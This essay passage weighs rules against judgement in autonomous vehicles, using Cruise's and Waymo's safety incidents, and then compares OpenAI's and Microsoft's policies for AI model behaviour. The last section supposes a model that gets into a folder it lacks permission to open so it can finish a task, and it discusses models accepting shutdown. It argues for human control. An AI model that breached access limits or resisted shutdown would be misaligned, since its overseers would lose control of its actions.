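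Some Cruise staff thought nobody could have been expected to plan for this, and called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through the first collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, and I think the record supports him. A case can be foreseeable even if no one thought of it in advance. Here, the car's own camera had captured the Nissan hitting her, and braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact altogether.

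The accident is also evidence against relying on prediction in ordinary cases. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She had left the lane by then, but the extra speed left less time to react when she was thrown back. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk. A simple rule against speeding up towards a person in a crosswalk would have forbidden it.

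On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Waymo and the freeway closures

Three years later, the same regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into roadworks, though nobody had been hurt.

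According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first incidents happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

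Waymo paused freeway trips again, recalled the software in 3,871 cars and began installing an update on 16 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be in one. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

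The fix didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states. The ban applies until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the DMV wants evidence about emergency vehicles as well as construction zones.

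Roadworks are foreseeable, and they come with signs, cones and flashing lights that a learner driver understands. In the terms of the invented example, these look like failures in ordinary cases, where judgement compares worst with rules. In both these failures and the school bus error, a competing aim overrode a clear duty to stay out or stay put.

A hard limit against crossing a line of cones could replace the ranking, but it would need two exceptions. Police sometimes direct traffic through the cones, and if a lorry swerves into the car's lane, an empty coned-off lane may be the only way to avoid a crash. A rule with those exceptions would be easier to check than a priority score, though it would still fail if the car didn't recognise the cones.

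The ban is blunt because it keeps Waymo's cars off all California freeways, even though nearly every mile has no roadworks at any given moment. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, so some passengers may ride in riskier human-driven cars instead. Still, the DMV could immediately check whether Waymo was obeying a ban, and one targeted fix had already failed.

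Waymo has imposed similar limits on itself. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo narrowed its approved operating conditions to exclude times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Narrowing the conditions is quicker than developing a car that can judge the depth of water. But the new limits may have been too loose. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets.

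Officials can impose some limits even faster. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, new state rules let officials respond to a public safety problem by closing an area to driverless vehicles while the incident lasts. Vehicles already inside must leave. A fire chief could therefore close three blocks around an unforeseen fire without relying on the cars to assess the danger.

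### Using judgement only where the rules run out

One compromise is to follow rules in ordinary cases and switch to judgement in unforeseen ones. In the invented example, suppose that one case in 1,000 is unforeseen, and that the machine recognises 80% of those but also mistakes 1% of ordinary cases for unforeseen ones. It would then fail about 165 times per million cases, compared with 400 for rules alone and 600 for judgement alone.

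Nearly half of those 165 failures come from the 20% of unforeseen cases that the machine doesn't recognise as unforeseen. The Cruise car made this mistake when it classified a very strange collision as a familiar one and responded accordingly.

#### Negotiating within hard limits

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, want machines to settle some value conflicts while they run. The paper uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" and "soft" ethics. Hard ethics is what law and safety rules require, and the machine may never negotiate about it. Soft ethics covers the remaining choices, on which reasonable people differ.

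Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Suppose aviation law keeps it below 120 metres. Ecologists want it to fly at 30 metres for sharper pictures, people in nearby houses want it at 80 for privacy, and low flights disturb birds in the nesting season. Autili and colleagues would have software negotiate on behalf of these groups and revise the result as circumstances change. The drone might fly at 30 metres over the marsh in autumn and at 80 near the houses all year round. Designers would specify how the drone collects preferences, detects conflicts and records its reasons, instead of specifying the height.

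The person who approves such a drone approves a procedure without knowing its results. That may be acceptable if every result inside the hard limits is tolerable, so the limits have to exclude every result that isn't. The procedure also has to represent people who never signed up, such as a walker on the marsh, and resist anyone who feeds it false preferences. Autili and colleagues raise these problems and say that they offer a research agenda, not a concrete solution.

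Speed is a further obstacle. A monitoring drone has minutes to settle how high to fly, but a car approaching a cyclist doesn't have time to consult anyone. The car could use the result of a negotiation held the night before, but that result would be a pre-approved constraint that expires soon.

#### Supervision by human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, try to put Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition into a car. Their software gives the car's behaviour a score between 0 and 1 from each of three points of view:

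- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver's score falls after more than 10 seconds spent within 12 metres behind a cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car must look for a new path, and it may temporarily lower the penalty for crossing the line.

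The team tested this in a single simulated scenario, with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

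The result is less adaptive than it sounds, because the "human reasons" are formulas that the researchers chose beforehand. The settings of these formulas matter a great deal. Under the published formula, for example, the policymaker's score doesn't fall below 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 metres over the centre line. Suryana and colleagues also say that the supervisor only detects problems. It doesn't resolve conflicts between the three points of view or capture how a driver decides whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic.

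A better rule might have removed the dilemma. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A car programmed with that exception wouldn't have to break a rule for an impatient passenger. Engineers could still use the supervisor during testing to find rules that frustrate everyone they affect.

#### Learning between versions

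The third compromise lets machines learn from experience only through approved software updates. Cars in service record what went wrong, engineers use the records to improve the software, and someone approves the new version before any car runs it. The fleet still adapts, but each car keeps the behaviour that people assessed, in line with vehicle rules that don't let software modify itself on the road.

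A system that does not learn in service adapts slowly. The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus because of the August release was on 22 September 2025. Engineers traced the cause in October, and the last car received the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Learning in service might have been faster, but it might also have taught some cars to pass stopped buses without anybody noticing, since a car that does so without hitting anyone arrives sooner.

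Approval between versions is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The August release introduced the school bus error, and the June update didn't keep cars out of roadworks in November. A sensible minimum is to test every new version against every past failure, including those that seem unrelated to the change. Knight Capital skipped this kind of check when it moved its order counter and never retested the old code.

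### Two policies for AI models

AI companies face the same choice when deciding how general-purpose models should behave. These models answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own, so they encounter far more unforeseen cases than a self-driving car does.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people want, but the model should serve what they value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations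 their instructions don't cover.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

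Suppose someone asks a model to send a report by five o'clock, but the file is in a folder the model has no permission to open. Under Microsoft's draft, the model should report that it has failed, even if it has found a way into the folder. OpenAI's approach probably leads to the same answer, since a user who wants a report on time rarely wants the model to breach security to get it. The two approaches are more likely to differ where no rule applies. If the report is accessible but contains a colleague's medical details, a model with good judgement would ask before sending it, whereas a model that only checks for broken rules would send it without asking.

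Microsoft's priority seems right for rules about access and shutdown. The people who set them may have reasons the model has no access to, and a failed task usually does little harm. But failing is itself a fallback action and can be harmful. A model that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave half of them in each system, so whoever approves the task should also decide how the model should stop.

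Both documents describe behaviour that the companies want training to produce, but training, unlike a lift interlock, doesn't guarantee the result. A separate program that controls which folders the model can open would enforce the rule about permissions much more reliably, but no such program could determine that a colleague's medical details don't belong in the report.
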